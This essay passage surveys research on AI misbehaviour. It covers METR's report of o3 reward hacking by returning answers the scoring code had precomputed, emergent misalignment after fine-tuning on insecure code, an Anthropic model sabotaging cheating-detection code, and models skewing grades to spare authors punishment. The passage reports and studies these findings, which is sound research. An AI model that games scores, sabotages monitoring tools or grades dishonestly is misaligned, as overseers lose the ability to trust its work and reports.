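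More capable models have sought high scores in ways that went against intentions they could describe. In June 2025, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research-engineering tasks. In one task, which was to write a faster program, it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated. In a larger set of tasks it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts, perhaps because it could not see how METR would score the tasks. When METR later asked the model ten times whether such a strategy matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

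Unlike our ancestors, who had no concept of genetic fitness, o3 had a usable idea of what its users wanted, yet it still acted to raise its score. This counts against the hope that an AI that understands people's wishes will act on them. It does not show that o3 valued scores for their own sake, since training may have given it only a habit of doing whatever passes the test.

Training can also spread a trait well beyond the behaviour it rewards. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect almost disappeared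 when the researchers kept the same code but had the users ask for insecure code for a class.

Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result from more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behaviour also worsened in ways that no one had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

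They then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated and earned the points, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The criterion and the rewarded actions were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. A model that has learned from human writing seems to learn partly from what an action means in context, and cheating with permission means something different from cheating without it. Natural selection has no counterpart, because describing a gene differently does not change how it spreads. This sensitivity to context gives developers a way to influence goals that breeders never had, but also another way to teach something they did not intend.

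There is also some evidence that models act on preferences about consequences. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things, but it describes an Anthropic test that suggests otherwise. Models grading transcripts gave good grades about 74% of the time when they learned that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a good grade would. A model grading only for accuracy would have given the same grades in both cases. The account is second-hand, and a wish to spare others from punishment is hardly alien. It could have come from human writing or from training meant to make the models kind, but the models had not been instructed to act on it.
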